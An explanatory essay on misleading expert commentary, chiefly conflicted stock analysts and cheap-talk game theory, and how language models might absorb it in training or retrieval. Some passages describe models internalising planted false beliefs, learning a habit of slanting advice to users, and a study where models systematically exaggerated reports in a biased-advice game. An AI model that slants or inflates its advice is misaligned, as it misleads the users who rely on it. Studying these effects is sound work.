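# What AI models learn from expert commentary written to mislead competitors

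## What counts as misleading expert commentary, and how does a model come to read it?

Experts in finance, computer security and international affairs publish share ratings, reports on who carried out a cyberattack, and essays on what a government will do next. Some of these experts compete with their readers, or work for clients who do, and can gain when readers believe something false. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text that can include such analysis, and they may retrieve more of it while answering a question.

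A case from the dot-com years is a simple example of the practice. In a civil *Complaint* against Henry Blodget, the senior internet analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that a professional investor asked him on May 6, 2001 which shares were worth buying at that moment. Blodget allegedly replied that he would have named GoTo.com and Homestore.com, but that both had risen strongly and were "overdone". The SEC also alleged that four days later he issued a report repeating Merrill's top rating, "buy", on Homestore, and that the bank published reports recommending GoTo on May 22 and 23. According to the SEC's press release, two industry regulators, NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, found the GoTo research materially misleading because it contradicted negative views that the analysts expressed in private. Blodget settled with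 the SEC without admitting or denying its allegations (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2022, *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*).

On Merrill's scale, "buy" meant an expected rise of more than 20% within twelve months. On April 26, Blodget had set a price objective of $35 for Homestore, about 22% above its share price of $28.73. By May 10 the shares had risen to $32.56. If the objective still stood, the remaining gain was about 7.5%, which fell within the scale's "neutral" range of a 10% fall to a 10% rise. The reports in the case printed the rating in bold capitals but did not print these percentages.

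### What the term covers

Misleading commentary is published analysis whose author expects it to leave some readers with a false belief that benefits the author. The definition uses "expects" rather than the stronger "intends" because an author like Blodget need not have wished to harm small investors. According to the SEC, Merrill's analysts were under pressure to please companies that might hire its bankers, and the readers' mistake was a foreseeable result. A junior colleague did foresee it. During the work on GoTo's first rating, the colleague complained by email that hypothetical retail clients "john and mary smith are losing their retirement" to keep GoTo's finance chief happy.

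According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), many philosophers use "deceive" only for causing a false belief on purpose, but use "mislead" for accidents as well. Deceiving also requires that someone come to hold the false belief, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Misleading commentary, as the term is used here, is like a lie in that a report that fools no one still counts as misleading if its author expected it to fool readers.

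Researchers need an observable criterion to count cases. De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007), in *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts’ Misleading Behavior*, studied analysts whose public disclosures differed from their private beliefs. Investigators could establish the difference largely because they had the analysts' emails. This criterion is workable, but it can miss an author who believes every sentence he publishes and still expects readers to draw the wrong conclusion. It also requires a record of the author's private beliefs, which outsiders hardly ever have.

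Without such a record, misleading commentary is easy to confuse with honest error, a false claim that its author believes, because the wording can be identical. Ordinary bias is also hard to rule out. An analyst at a bank with a stake in a company may sincerely like the company. De Franco and colleagues cite an argument that this should happen often, because firms about to sell shares may choose banks whose analysts already think well of them. A favourable rating from a conflicted bank is therefore weak evidence of insincerity.

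Advertising differs because readers know who is paying and can discount its claims accordingly, even if some are lies. They can't do this if the payment is hidden. Some banks in De Franco and colleagues' sample, for example, allegedly took money for covering a company without telling investors.

Keeping a secret is different from misleading people. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors could not sue under one anti-fraud rule over a company's silence unless the silence made something the company had said misleading. Justice Sotomayor, quoted by SCOTUSblog, illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake and either doesn't mention it or tells the parents about having had "dessert". The ruling concerns one rule of securities law, but the distinction is useful elsewhere. A trading firm that publishes nothing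 about its best strategy keeps its rivals ignorant, but it doesn't give them a false belief or add false sentences to the text a model might learn from.

### The forms it takes

The plainest form of misleading commentary is the false statement. Under the traditional definition, a statement is a lie if the speaker believes it is false, even if it turns out to be true. In markets, a statement's sincerity often doesn't match its accuracy. On January 11, 2001, Blodget published a first report on GoTo with a long-term "buy" rating. The same day, a client asked by email what was interesting about the company except banking fees, and he answered "nothin". GoTo traded at around $10 that week and closed at $21.92 on May 4, so a reader who followed the insincere advice could have doubled their money. The report misled readers about what Blodget thought, so checking old recommendations against later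 prices will not reveal which of them were sincere.

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because its author leaves out a relevant fact. In October 2000, Blodget agreed in an email, in cruder words, that 24/7 Media's advertising software was bad. In his November 8 report, he wrote that he hoped to hear more about the software's progress in the market. Philosophers use the word "paltering" for deliberately misleading someone with a true statement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her reply is true, but she went out with him the night before.

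Selective emphasis is harder to identify, because the damaging facts may all be public and the author only chooses how much to emphasize them. In his January 26, 2001 report on the internet provider Excite@Home, Blodget acknowledged a weak quarter and a dismal outlook. Three days later he told a Merrill financial consultant that as a standalone business "it's falling apart". The next report cited by the SEC, dated March 8, kept the second-best rating, "accumulate", and described the tone at the company's latest conference as very upbeat. The tone may have been upbeat, it is hard to call any single sentence in the report false, and an honest optimist could have written the same thing.

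An author can also give good and bad cases the same vague label. Merrill's scale had five grades, but between 1999 and 2001 Blodget never gave an internet share either of the bottom two, and an analyst in his group described a double "accumulate" as "still our lowest rating". In the published version of their study, Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024) describe how an analyst can profit from such a label by giving high-value and lower-value shares the same favourable public rating and privately telling a fund client which are which.

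This is worse for the reader than exaggeration, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten shares trade at $100 each, five are worth $120 and five $80, and all ten are rated "buy". An outsider who buys all ten pays a fair price on average but learns nothing. The client buys the five worth $120 and sells the other five. If every rating were one grade too high, the outsider could correct for it by subtracting a grade. That doesn't work here, because the good and bad shares have the same rating. Hirshleifer and colleagues describe this as adding noise to public recommendations, in contrast to the one-directional bias that earlier research documented.

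Ratings of this kind come close to what economists call cheap talk, a message that is free to send and that the receiver cannot check when it arrives. Under Merrill's definition, a "buy" rating, which takes a second to type, can take up to a year to test.

People can mislead others by planting evidence, without writing any commentary themselves. They might pack a bag as if for a holiday to catch a thief, or name a false meeting time on a telephone line they know the police are tapping. Similarly, an intruder can leave another group's tools in a computer network to mislead the analysts who investigate the break-in. If those analysts then publish the wrong culprit's name, their error is honest, so examining their motives would not reveal the deception.

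### The reader nobody had in mind

An author may intend to mislead a rival, a client or the public. In the Merrill case, the target was the public. The professional client got the franker view, and nothing in the SEC's account suggests that Blodget was trying to fool competing banks. Commentary that misleads rivals is a narrower category than misleading commentary in general, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

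Published analysis also spreads beyond its first audience. The bank research that De Franco and colleagues studied was carried by data services such as Bloomberg and by television interviews, so it could reach investors who were not the banks' clients. A language model is a more distant reader and an unintended one, since nobody at Merrill in 2001 was writing for one. Even the police on the tapped line are better placed, in a sense, because the speakers have them in mind and choose the falsehood for them. What a model learns from an analyst's report depends on choices the analyst made with other readers' beliefs in mind.

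Human professionals have some defences. The client who asked what was interesting about GoTo "except banking fees" was showing vigilance, which means judging how far to believe a speaker by the speaker's intentions and incentives. People in the trade could also know that "accumulate" was faint praise. A model trained only on the report has just the word and its dictionary meaning. Regulators published Blodget's emails, so a model can in principle read both the recommendation and the emails that exposed it, but such evidence is available only for authors who were caught.

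### Three routes into a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next piece of text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting those numbers. A program runs through the training corpus, the body of text that developers have assembled for the model to learn from. At each point, it compares the model's prediction with the piece of text that actually follows, then shifts the parameters slightly to make that piece more probable. The procedure itself does not mark sentences as true or false, so the same words in the same context push the parameters in the same direction whether the analyst who wrote them was sincere or not. After pretraining, the model retains the parameters but no longer has access to the documents.

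Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A bank might fine-tune a general model on its archive of research notes so that the model writes and reasons more like its analysts. Fine-tuning adjusts the model in much the same way as pretraining, but notes that were a tiny part of the pretraining data, along with any slant they have, may now make up most of the training data.

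In retrieval, a search program fetches documents in response to a user's question and places them in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. These documents affect only that conversation and do not change the model's parameters. They may carry source markers, meaning anything in a document that shows who wrote it, such as a name, a web domain or a tag. Training documents can carry source markers too, unless someone has removed them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, explain that a marker might matter in training because knowing what a Wikipedia article contains probably helps a model predict other text more than knowing what a post on the anonymous message board 4chan contains.

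One misleading report can take all these routes, and a model may meet it in the prompt after having trained on it years earlier.

### Repeating a claim and believing it

Krasheninnikov and colleagues say a model "internalises" a training document when it treats the content as true in answering related questions. This is stronger than repeating a claim, which a model can often do once it has seen it. In their example, a model has internalised the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to the extent that it suggests travelling to Rome rather than Paris when someone asks how to get to the tower.

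Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, separately measure different aspects of how far a model has internalised a false claim. One is generality, or whether the model applies the claim in other tasks. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might use the wrong temperature in code it writes for a smart oven. Another is robustness, or whether the claim survives when the model reasons for longer or an opponent argues against it. They also check whether the model's internal representation of the claim resembles its representations of true statements. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so internalising is a matter of degree.

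Their method also reflects how seldom false claims appear alone. Before training a model on a false fact, they write several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background and consequences. The equivalent in published commentary is a coherent falsehood, a set of false claims that follow one rule or story and so agree with one another. For example, if ten analysts justified unwarranted "buy" ratings by citing the same imaginary recovery in online advertising, their notes would seem to corroborate one another.

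The distinction between repeating and internalising helps separate the things a model might learn from the Merrill reports. A model that can state that Merrill rated Homestore a "buy" in May 2001 has learned something true. If it goes on to treat Homestore as a bargain at $32.56, it has internalised the analyst's claim. It might instead learn that analysts whose banks want a company's business may praise that company in public whatever they think of it, which is accurate and would help the model read the next report. Or it might pick up the habit of misleading, and give its own users slanted advice on matters unrelated to Homestore or shares.

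These outcomes call for different tests. Asking about the share would expose the false claim, and asking how far to trust a broker's rating would show whether the model knows about the authors. The habit would appear only when somebody relies on the model's advice. The outcomes can also coexist. A model might explain conflicts of interest fluently and still, when asked about a particular company, repeat the conflicted analyst's view as its own. The training task does not determine which outcomes to expect, because predicting the next line of an analyst's report requires knowing what analysts write, and a model can know that whether or not it believes them. A slanted answer to a user who wanted a straight one would be evidence of the habit, but a slanted report that the user requested would not prove it.

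## When does an expert gain by misleading rivals?

Rivals know that an expert might profit from their mistakes, and a false report achieves nothing if they ignore it. The expert therefore gains by misleading them only when they have some reason to believe the report. Economists have studied those reasons since the early 1980s, mostly with game theory. They look for an equilibrium, in which neither the writer nor the reader has a reason to change strategy given what the other is doing.

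### Talk that costs nothing

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed an expert who knows a number that a reader needs, such as the quality of a share. The expert sends a cheap-talk message, and the reader acts on it. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under standard assumptions, the expert in effect reveals only which range the number falls in. In their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof of this theorem and supplied a correct proof.

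A standard version of the model has exact answers. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas. The number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The reader wants an estimate equal to the true number, while the expert wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the reader's estimate and the estimate they wanted. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the reader knows it.

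Exactly honest reporting can't last here. If the reader believed every figure, an expert who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. A reader who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the expert would report 0.7, and the exaggeration would keep growing until the reported figure reached the top of the scale.

The reader can still trust two vague messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". A reader estimates 0.15 after the low message and 0.65 after the high one, the middle of each range. An expert who sees exactly 0.3 wants the reader to estimate 0.4, halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so that expert doesn't care which message to send. An expert who sees a lower value prefers the low message and one who sees a higher value prefers the high message, so no expert gains by lying.

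Three messages would not work. The formulas require each range to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4, so three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2 on a scale that is only 1 long. An expert with a smaller bias can be more precise, using up to four messages at a bias of 0.04 and seven at 0.01. At a bias of 0.25 or above, the expert can't credibly convey anything.

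Vagueness hurts both the reader and the expert. The reader's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 for a reader who gets no message. The expert's average loss is about 0.041, but would be only 0.010 if the reader always knew the exact number. The expert would therefore gain from a binding promise to be honest, but can't make one through cheap talk.

A rival who simply wants the reader to be wrong has a larger conflict of interest than this expert, who wants the reader to be slightly too optimistic. If every improvement in the reader's knowledge hurts the rival, no message can be both believable and useful. The reader can't solve this by assuming the opposite of what the rival signals. In a well-known Chinese story, the general Kongming lit campfires on the road where he had set an ambush. His fleeing enemy Cao Cao took the fires for a bluff, chose that road and was caught.

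### Readers who take the words literally

The reader in this model knows the expert's bias and is right on average. Real audiences also include people who take an expert at their word. If the expert's two messages are "weak" and "excellent", a literal reader might take "excellent" to mean 0.9. Shares labeled "excellent" are worth 0.65 on average, so this reader overestimates their average value by 0.25.

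An expert who can count on a reader to take reports literally has no need to be vague. If the expert sees 0.5 and reports 0.6, the reader believes it. The reader's estimate is 0.1 too high whenever the true number is below 0.9, and the error shrinks above that because the scale ends at 1. This reader's average squared error is only about 0.009, less than a third of the error of a reader who knows the bias, because the expert has a reason to give the literal reader precise figures. But the literal reader's errors are all in the direction the expert wants. Someone who buys a hundred shares on this advice will overpay for nearly all of them, whereas the informed reader's errors tend to cancel out.

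Readers who take claims literally make exaggeration profitable, which also makes it harder for honest writers to be understood. Once most people in a trade exaggerate, experienced readers assume every claim is inflated, so an analyst who calls a decent company "decent" will seem to be hinting that something is wrong with it.

Language models exaggerate in the same way when put in the expert's position. Hasani Balyani and colleagues told eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the true number, the bias and the payoffs, and made 39,569 attempts to get a message from them. Under the ordinary instructions, the models mostly reported the true number plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

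This exaggeration gains nothing against a reader who knows the bias, because they can subtract it and recover the exact number. Some models did better when the researchers told them how many ranges the equilibrium had. With that hint, the models built for step-by-step reasoning named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. The game is artificial, since real advisers seldom publish an exact figure for their bias. It also tests models as writers rather than as readers of expert commentary.

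### Why rival firms can't announce their costs

Competing manufacturers face a similar problem when they tell each other about their costs. Suppose two firms make the same product and each decides how much to produce. The more they produce in total, the lower the price both receive. A firm that expects its rival to produce a lot will therefore cut back, so each firm wants to look like an efficient, high-volume producer.

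In 1993 the economist Amir Ziv showed that the incentive to mislead rivals prevents honest cost announcements in a standard model of two competing firms. Goltsman and Pavlov (2014) explain why in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*. If rivals believed cost announcements, every firm would announce the lowest possible cost, whatever its real cost.

In their example, the price equals 3 minus total output, and each firm's cost per unit is either 0 or 2. A low-cost firm always produces at full capacity, set here at 0.8 for illustration. If two high-cost firms are honest, each produces a third of a unit and earns a profit of about 0.11. If one falsely claims to have low costs and its rival believes it, the rival cuts its output to 0.1. The liar then produces 0.45 and earns about 0.20, nearly twice as much as when both are honest. But the rival can work this out, so it ignores the claim. Both firms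 would earn more on average if they could commit to honesty in advance.

The result depends on rivals being unable to check the claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates models of cheap talk from models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. If firms could prove their costs, the most efficient firm would do so. Rivals would then assume that any silent firm was less efficient, so the next most efficient firm would have a reason to prove its costs too, and so on. An audited figure can therefore deserve much more trust than the same figure claimed in an interview.

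Goltsman and Pavlov also found exceptions. Their proof that announcements convey nothing assumes, among other things, that the two firms' costs are unrelated and that every firm finds it worthwhile to produce something. When such assumptions fail, some honest communication may be possible.

A trusted mediator can also help keep firms honest. Suppose both firms report their costs privately to a mediator, who makes an announcement only if both have reported high costs. A high-cost firm that lies still gets its rival to produce less, but it no longer learns how much the rival will produce. With a capacity of 0.8, a high-cost firm does better by being honest if its rival has at least about a 75% chance of having low costs. Goltsman and Pavlov point to the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American sugar refiners that operated from 1928 to 1936. The economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin have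 suggested that it may have gathered and combined its members' figures confidentially to keep them honest. If that is right, industry totals may be more reliable than what each firm publishes about itself.

### When competitors tell each other the truth

Competitors do share useful information. Fund managers in the same city trade more like one another than like managers elsewhere, which suggests that they swap ideas even though each wants to outperform the rest.

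Economists have explained this with a model in which ideas build on one another. Two engineers at rival firms, for example, might take turns improving a design. Each can share a real improvement, keep quiet, or share a fake that the other will recognise as useless only after the conversation ends. If each engineer would have the same ideas whatever the other revealed, an engineer would always gain by faking, because the rival would miss out on a real improvement and still reply honestly. But if neither can find the next improvement without knowing the last one, an engineer who shares a fake will get nothing useful back.

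Honesty then depends on how much the engineers compete and how much they can expect in return. Let *p* be the chance that the other engineer finds the next improvement, *v* the value of each improvement as a fraction of the previous one's, and *c* the share of customers for whom the two firms compete. The engineers can keep telling each other the truth as long as *p* × *v* is at least *c*. For example, if *p* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.95, they can do so as long as the firms compete for no more than 47.5% of their customers.

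When the condition fails, the engineers in this model keep quiet rather than lie. Inventing a fake idea takes some effort, and an engineer who has stopped sharing real ideas won't get anything useful back whether or not they lie. So competition can make people share less without making them say anything false.

Ideas little better than gossip can also spread widely, but the most valuable ones stay in small groups. Suppose the two engineers finish their conversation and one of them considers talking to a third firm. That engineer would have to hand over the whole improved design in the hope of getting one more improvement back. With the same values of *p* and *v*, and with each firm competing with its neighbour for 10% of customers, the engineer will share a design with up to six improvements, but one with seven or more is too valuable to give away.

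A published article reaches every competitor at once, and most of them share nothing in return, so this reason for honesty is weak for public commentary. Authors can have other reasons to be honest. A fund manager who has already bought a promising share wants everyone to know the good news, because their buying will raise its price. But a manager stuck with a bad share has the same incentive to spread good news about it.

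### Building up trust and spending it

Readers often see the same expert's work many times, and a good record gives them a reason to believe the next report. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are unclear. Advisers become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and the theory describes when they gain by using that credibility to mislead.

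Suppose an adviser could gain $1 million by lying today or $10 million by lying next year, and readers will stop listening once they catch a lie. The adviser gains most by telling the truth today and lying next year. Until then, the adviser's record looks the same as an honest person's. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that players in models of this kind usually build trust early, then destroy it by exploiting it. In their own model, a spy with secret intelligence about an adversary holds off using it in order to seem ignorant, and the adversary then acts more openly.

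A single lie does not always give an adviser away, because honest experts make mistakes too. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders whose private information is imperfect, and shows that such insiders can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

Ordinary errors can make an analyst's lies hard to detect. Suppose an honest analyst's calls are right 75% of the time, and a dishonest analyst with equally good information reports the opposite of what they believe in one call out of ten. The honest analyst is wrong 25% of the time and the dishonest one 30% of the time. If a reader initially thinks an analyst is 60% likely to be honest, one wrong call should lower that figure only to about 56%. It would take roughly 300 calls for the gap between the two error rates to reach twice the typical random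 variation, and few analysts make that many comparable calls on one subject.

An opportunistic expert who is honest on nine small questions and lies on the tenth, important one leaves a public record of mostly true statements. Someone who checked a random sample of them would conclude that the expert was reliable, and would be most mistaken on the most important questions.

Concern for reputation can also distort honest people's advice. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considered an adviser who shares the reader's goals but fears looking biased. Suppose a biased adviser says "buy" about every share, while an honest adviser judges shares correctly 75% of the time. A reader who hears "buy" and later sees the share do well should still become slightly more suspicious, because the biased adviser praises every good share and the honest adviser praises only three-quarters of them. If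 the reader was initially 60% confident that the adviser was honest, that confidence falls to about 53%.

In Morris's model, the biased adviser is like a salesperson who always pushes in one known direction. An honest adviser who cares enough about being believed in future may therefore avoid saying "buy" even when it is true. Morris gives the example of a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. If future influence matters enough to honest advisers, the advice carries no information at all. In Sobel's and Benabou and Laroque's models, the dishonest adviser is like a rival who wants the reader to be wrong, in either direction, so honest advisers can tell the truth without damaging their reputations.

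### How much a "buy" is worth

A reader who can't tell honest analysts from dishonest ones can still work out how much to trust them as a group. Suppose half of all stocks are good and half are bad, and one randomly chosen analyst covers each stock. Honest analysts, who make up 60% of the total, are never wrong and say "buy" only when a stock is good. The other 40% say "buy" about every stock.

Among 100 stocks, all 50 of the good ones get a "buy". So do 20 of the 50 bad ones, because 40% of those have an analyst who praises everything. Since 50 of the 70 "buy" ratings are for good stocks, a stock rated "buy" has a 71% chance of being good. A reader who fully trusts the rating overestimates that chance at 100%, and one who ignores it underestimates it at 50%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, gives the same answer. In Morris's version, with perfectly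 informed honest advisers, the chance is 1/(2 − 0.6), where 0.6 is the share of advisers who are honest.

The other 30 stocks don't get a "buy", and all of them are bad. Only an honest analyst ever withholds praise, so a lukewarm report is much stronger evidence than an enthusiastic one.

Agreement between analysts helps only if their motives are independent. If two analysts chosen separately at random both say "buy" about the same stock, the second "buy" raises the chance that the stock is good from 71% to about 86%. But if both work for a bank that either makes all its analysts praise everything or lets them all be honest, the second "buy" adds nothing and the chance stays at 71%. Ten "buy" notes on the stock from that bank would take up ten times as much space in a training corpus as one note but provide no more evidence.

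The percentages here are invented. The calculation requires an estimate of how many analysts are honest. A reader can't get that estimate from the ratings alone and needs data on how real analysts behave.

### Patents and secrets

An expert can also mislead rivals with a document in which every sentence is true. *Using patents to mislead rivals* (Langinier, 2005) models two firms racing to innovate. One has made an invention and knows better than its rival how much room there is to improve it. A patent makes the invention public, and Langinier showed that the first firm may use its decision to patent to mislead the other about what remains to be discovered.

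Suppose engineers in an industry expect firms to patent inventions that have reached a dead end and to keep quiet about promising ones. A firm could then patent a promising invention so that its rival takes it for a dead end and gives up on improving it. The patent might describe the invention accurately, so a fact-checker would find no errors in it, but the rival would still draw the wrong conclusion from the firm's decision to file. Langinier's model shows that this can be a sensible strategy, but not how often firms use it.

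People may also prefer this kind of deception to outright lying. *Deceptive Communication* describes an experiment in which people with a conflict of interest could lie or evade the truth. They preferred evasion, especially when it was a partial truth, because they did not want to deceive others or to be seen as deceptive. If experts are similar, their misleading articles will contain more half-truths than false statements, and half-truths are harder to find by checking one sentence at a time.

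Often, though, the simplest way to keep an advantage is to publish nothing. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models a firm that has found a cheaper way to make something. Describing the method shows competitors how strong the firm is, which may persuade them to produce less, but it also teaches them the method. The firm can choose how much to hold back, but unlike in cheap talk, it can't exaggerate, because it can't describe a method it doesn't have.

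In Anton and Yao's model, how much a firm should disclose depends on the size of its invention. Firms patent small inventions and describe them in full, because copying them isn't worth the legal risk for rivals. They patent medium-sized inventions but keep part of the knowledge secret, and rivals copy what they can and expect to pay damages. When legal protection is weak enough, firms protect very large inventions mainly by keeping them secret.

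Some evidence supports the assumption that patents offer limited protection. Anton and Yao cite a survey in which American firms rated secrecy as more important than patents for profiting from their inventions. They also cite a study of 48 innovations in which competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented ones within four years. But the Ford Motor Company revealed a great deal about its moving assembly line without legal protection, and Anton and Yao suggest it may have done so partly to show competitors how cheaply it could make cars.

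These models cover products and manufacturing methods, but traders and intelligence analysts have a similar reason to stay silent. A trading strategy can lose its value once others copy it, and a government that explains how it knows something may lose its source. So public text about competitive fields probably omits much of the best knowledge and mixes truth with distortion.

For a language model, missing knowledge is a different problem from misleading commentary. A model could learn to treat a "buy" as a 71% chance, but discounting can't recover a method that nobody has published. The model would have to work out the method or find it in a document that became public against its owner's wishes, such as an email released in a lawsuit. If a user asks for the best techniques in an industry, a model that relies on published text may instead name the ones that firms were willing to reveal.

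## How common is misleading commentary in financial markets?

Economists have good evidence that some financial analysts recommend shares more favourably than they privately think is justified, but no reliable estimate of how many do. Researchers seldom get to read analysts' emails, so they look for behaviour that a sincere analyst would have little reason to show. The people misled are mostly small investors. There is much less evidence that analysts try to mislead rival professionals, who tend to know analysts' incentives and sometimes get better information in private.

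### Testing sincerity with two numbers

Analysts at investment banks and brokerages publish ratings such as "buy" and forecast companies' earnings per share. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company should be too optimistic in both. In their working paper *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2007, revised 2014), Malmendier and Shanthikumar used this idea to separate sincere optimism from strategic distortion, in which analysts slant their advice to serve their own interests.

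A strategic analyst has reason to inflate the rating but not the forecast. Small investors act on ratings, while large investors study forecasts and can check them as soon as the company announces its earnings. Company managers like high ratings too, but shortly before an announcement they often prefer low forecasts, because beating them looks good.

The data cover American companies on the three main US exchanges, with ratings starting in February 1994 and the sample ending in 2008. Malmendier and Shanthikumar call an analyst "affiliated" with a company if the analyst's bank helped with its initial public offering in the past five years or a later share offering in the past two. Affiliated analysts gave a "buy" or "strong buy" rating 63% of the time, compared with 54% for unaffiliated analysts. Only 7% of all ratings were negative, and 4% of those from affiliated analysts. But affiliated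 analysts' earnings forecasts were slightly lower than those of other analysts, although in the full sample that gap could easily be chance.

Affiliated analysts also kept a "strong buy" 40 days longer than unaffiliated analysts did, and dropped a "strong sell" 24 days sooner. If they had missed bad news about companies they liked, they should have been slow to update their forecasts too, but they updated those at almost exactly the same speed as unaffiliated analysts.

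These averages might still reflect differences between the analysts or between the companies. The main test therefore compares a rating and a forecast that the same analyst issued for the same share on the same day. It includes only companies that had recently sold shares, and only analysts who were affiliated with some companies but not others. Malmendier and Shanthikumar measured optimism against the consensus, the average of the ratings or forecasts then in force.

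When unaffiliated analysts rated a share above the consensus, their earnings forecasts tended to be slightly higher too, though the link was too weak to rule out chance. The more highly affiliated analysts rated a share, the lower their earnings forecasts were relative to the consensus. An increase of one standard deviation in an affiliated analyst's rating came with a forecast 59% more pessimistic than the average for affiliated analysts.

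The statistical support for this is moderate. Depending on the method, a difference this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance in roughly 2% to 5% of samples. These are one-tailed figures, and some versions would miss the usual 5% cut-off on the stricter two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction. The sample has 2,651 analysts, but 1,147 appear only once, so Malmendier and Shanthikumar could not follow most individuals as they moved between affiliated and unaffiliated companies.

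A sincere analyst might also combine a low forecast with a "buy" if they expected a bad year followed by strong growth. Malmendier and Shanthikumar checked this explanation against forecasts of long-term growth and found that affiliated analysts were less optimistic there too.

It is harder to rule out that the rating was sincere and the analyst lowered the forecast as a favour to managers who wanted to beat it. Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked for a related habit, in which analysts lower their forecasts step by step as the announcement approaches. When they compared similar analysts and companies, affiliation made no clear difference to this habit, which is some evidence against that explanation. A mismatch between an analyst's rating and forecast is still evidence that one of them is slanted, but it doesn't show which.

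The best predictor of a mismatch was the banking relationship, whether measured by affiliation or by the share of the company's previous offering that the analyst's bank had handled. A place on a magazine's "All-Star" list made no clear difference, nor did having many professional investors among the company's shareholders. Analysts at banks with loyal clients seemed, if anything, to distort more, though such banks might be expected to face less pressure to flatter their clients.

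### Why "more than half" is not a head count

Malmendier and Shanthikumar also scored each pair of messages and concluded from the scores that more than half of all analysts distort strategically. The score is the gap between the analyst's rating and the consensus rating, on a scale from 1 ("strong sell") to 5 ("strong buy"), minus the gap between the analyst's forecast and the consensus forecast, as a percentage of the share price. They treat any score above zero as strategic distortion, and 56% of the pairs in their main sample scored above zero.

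An invented example shows why this figure is hard to interpret. Suppose a share costs $50, its consensus rating is 3.7 and its consensus earnings forecast is $2.00. An analyst who says "strong buy" but forecasts only $1.90 has a rating gap of 1.3 and a forecast gap of −0.2, for a score of 1.5. A colleague who also says "strong buy" but forecasts $2.10 seems sincerely optimistic, yet still scores 1.1. To score zero, the colleague would have to forecast $2.65, about a third above the consensus.

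So the score can label ordinary enthusiasm as distortion. Many of the positive scores are also tiny. The median score was 0.02, so raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.02 would reduce the share of "distorters" from 56% to 50%. The comparison between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts is better evidence because it depends only on whether ratings and forecasts move together, which can be measured without putting them on one scale.

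The scores were somewhat consistent over time. After a positive score for a share, an analyst had a 62% chance of another positive score the next time they rated it, compared with 49% after a score that was not positive. When Malmendier and Shanthikumar also counted older ratings that were still in force, the figures were 75% and 34%. Some of that persistence is automatic, since one unchanged "buy" can be matched with several forecasts in a row. An analyst's scores for different shares were only weakly related, and the corresponding figures were 55% and 51%.

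The score was almost equally persistent for affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. Malmendier and Shanthikumar take this as a sign that strategic distortion extends well beyond banks with an obvious conflict of interest. It could, for example, come from analysts who want to generate trades for their brokerage. But the same result would appear if the score partly measured sincere enthusiasm, which also tends to last.

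The ratings themselves give a cruder estimate. Affiliated analysts issued "buy" or "strong buy" ratings nine percentage points more often than unaffiliated ones. If the companies were otherwise comparable and affiliation affected only the analysts' sincerity, about one in eleven affiliated ratings would be a "buy" or "strong buy" because of the conflict of interest. The true figure could be lower, because banks may win business from companies that their analysts already admire, or higher, because unaffiliated analysts have their own reasons to flatter companies.

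### Who believes the rating

To see who acted on this advice, Malmendier and Shanthikumar examined trades on the New York Stock Exchange between 1993 and 2002. They attributed trades of up to $20,000 to small investors and trades above $50,000 to large ones. Both groups bought more when an analyst raised a rating. Large investors reacted less to affiliated analysts than to unaffiliated ones, but small investors did not. Small investors also tended to buy after a new rating, whatever it was.

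Large and small investors differed even more in how they responded to forecasts. Large investors bought when an analyst raised a forecast and sold when an analyst lowered it, while small investors bought in both cases. When companies announced their actual earnings, small investors' tendency to buy was about 2.8 times as strong as large investors', and it did not vary significantly with how good or bad the news was.

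Small investors in these data behave much like the readers in models of biased advice who take the advice at face value. An inflated rating persuades them to buy and does little harm to the analyst's reputation among professionals, who have already discounted it. An inflated forecast would hurt that reputation, because professionals would remember the mistake, and it wouldn't persuade small investors, who ignore forecasts.

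### Funds that sell what the analyst recommends

Hirshleifer and colleagues looked for evidence that analysts privately tell favoured funds which of their "buy" ratings to ignore. They began with cases in which an analyst published a favourable recommendation of a share and a fund manager connected to that analyst sold it.

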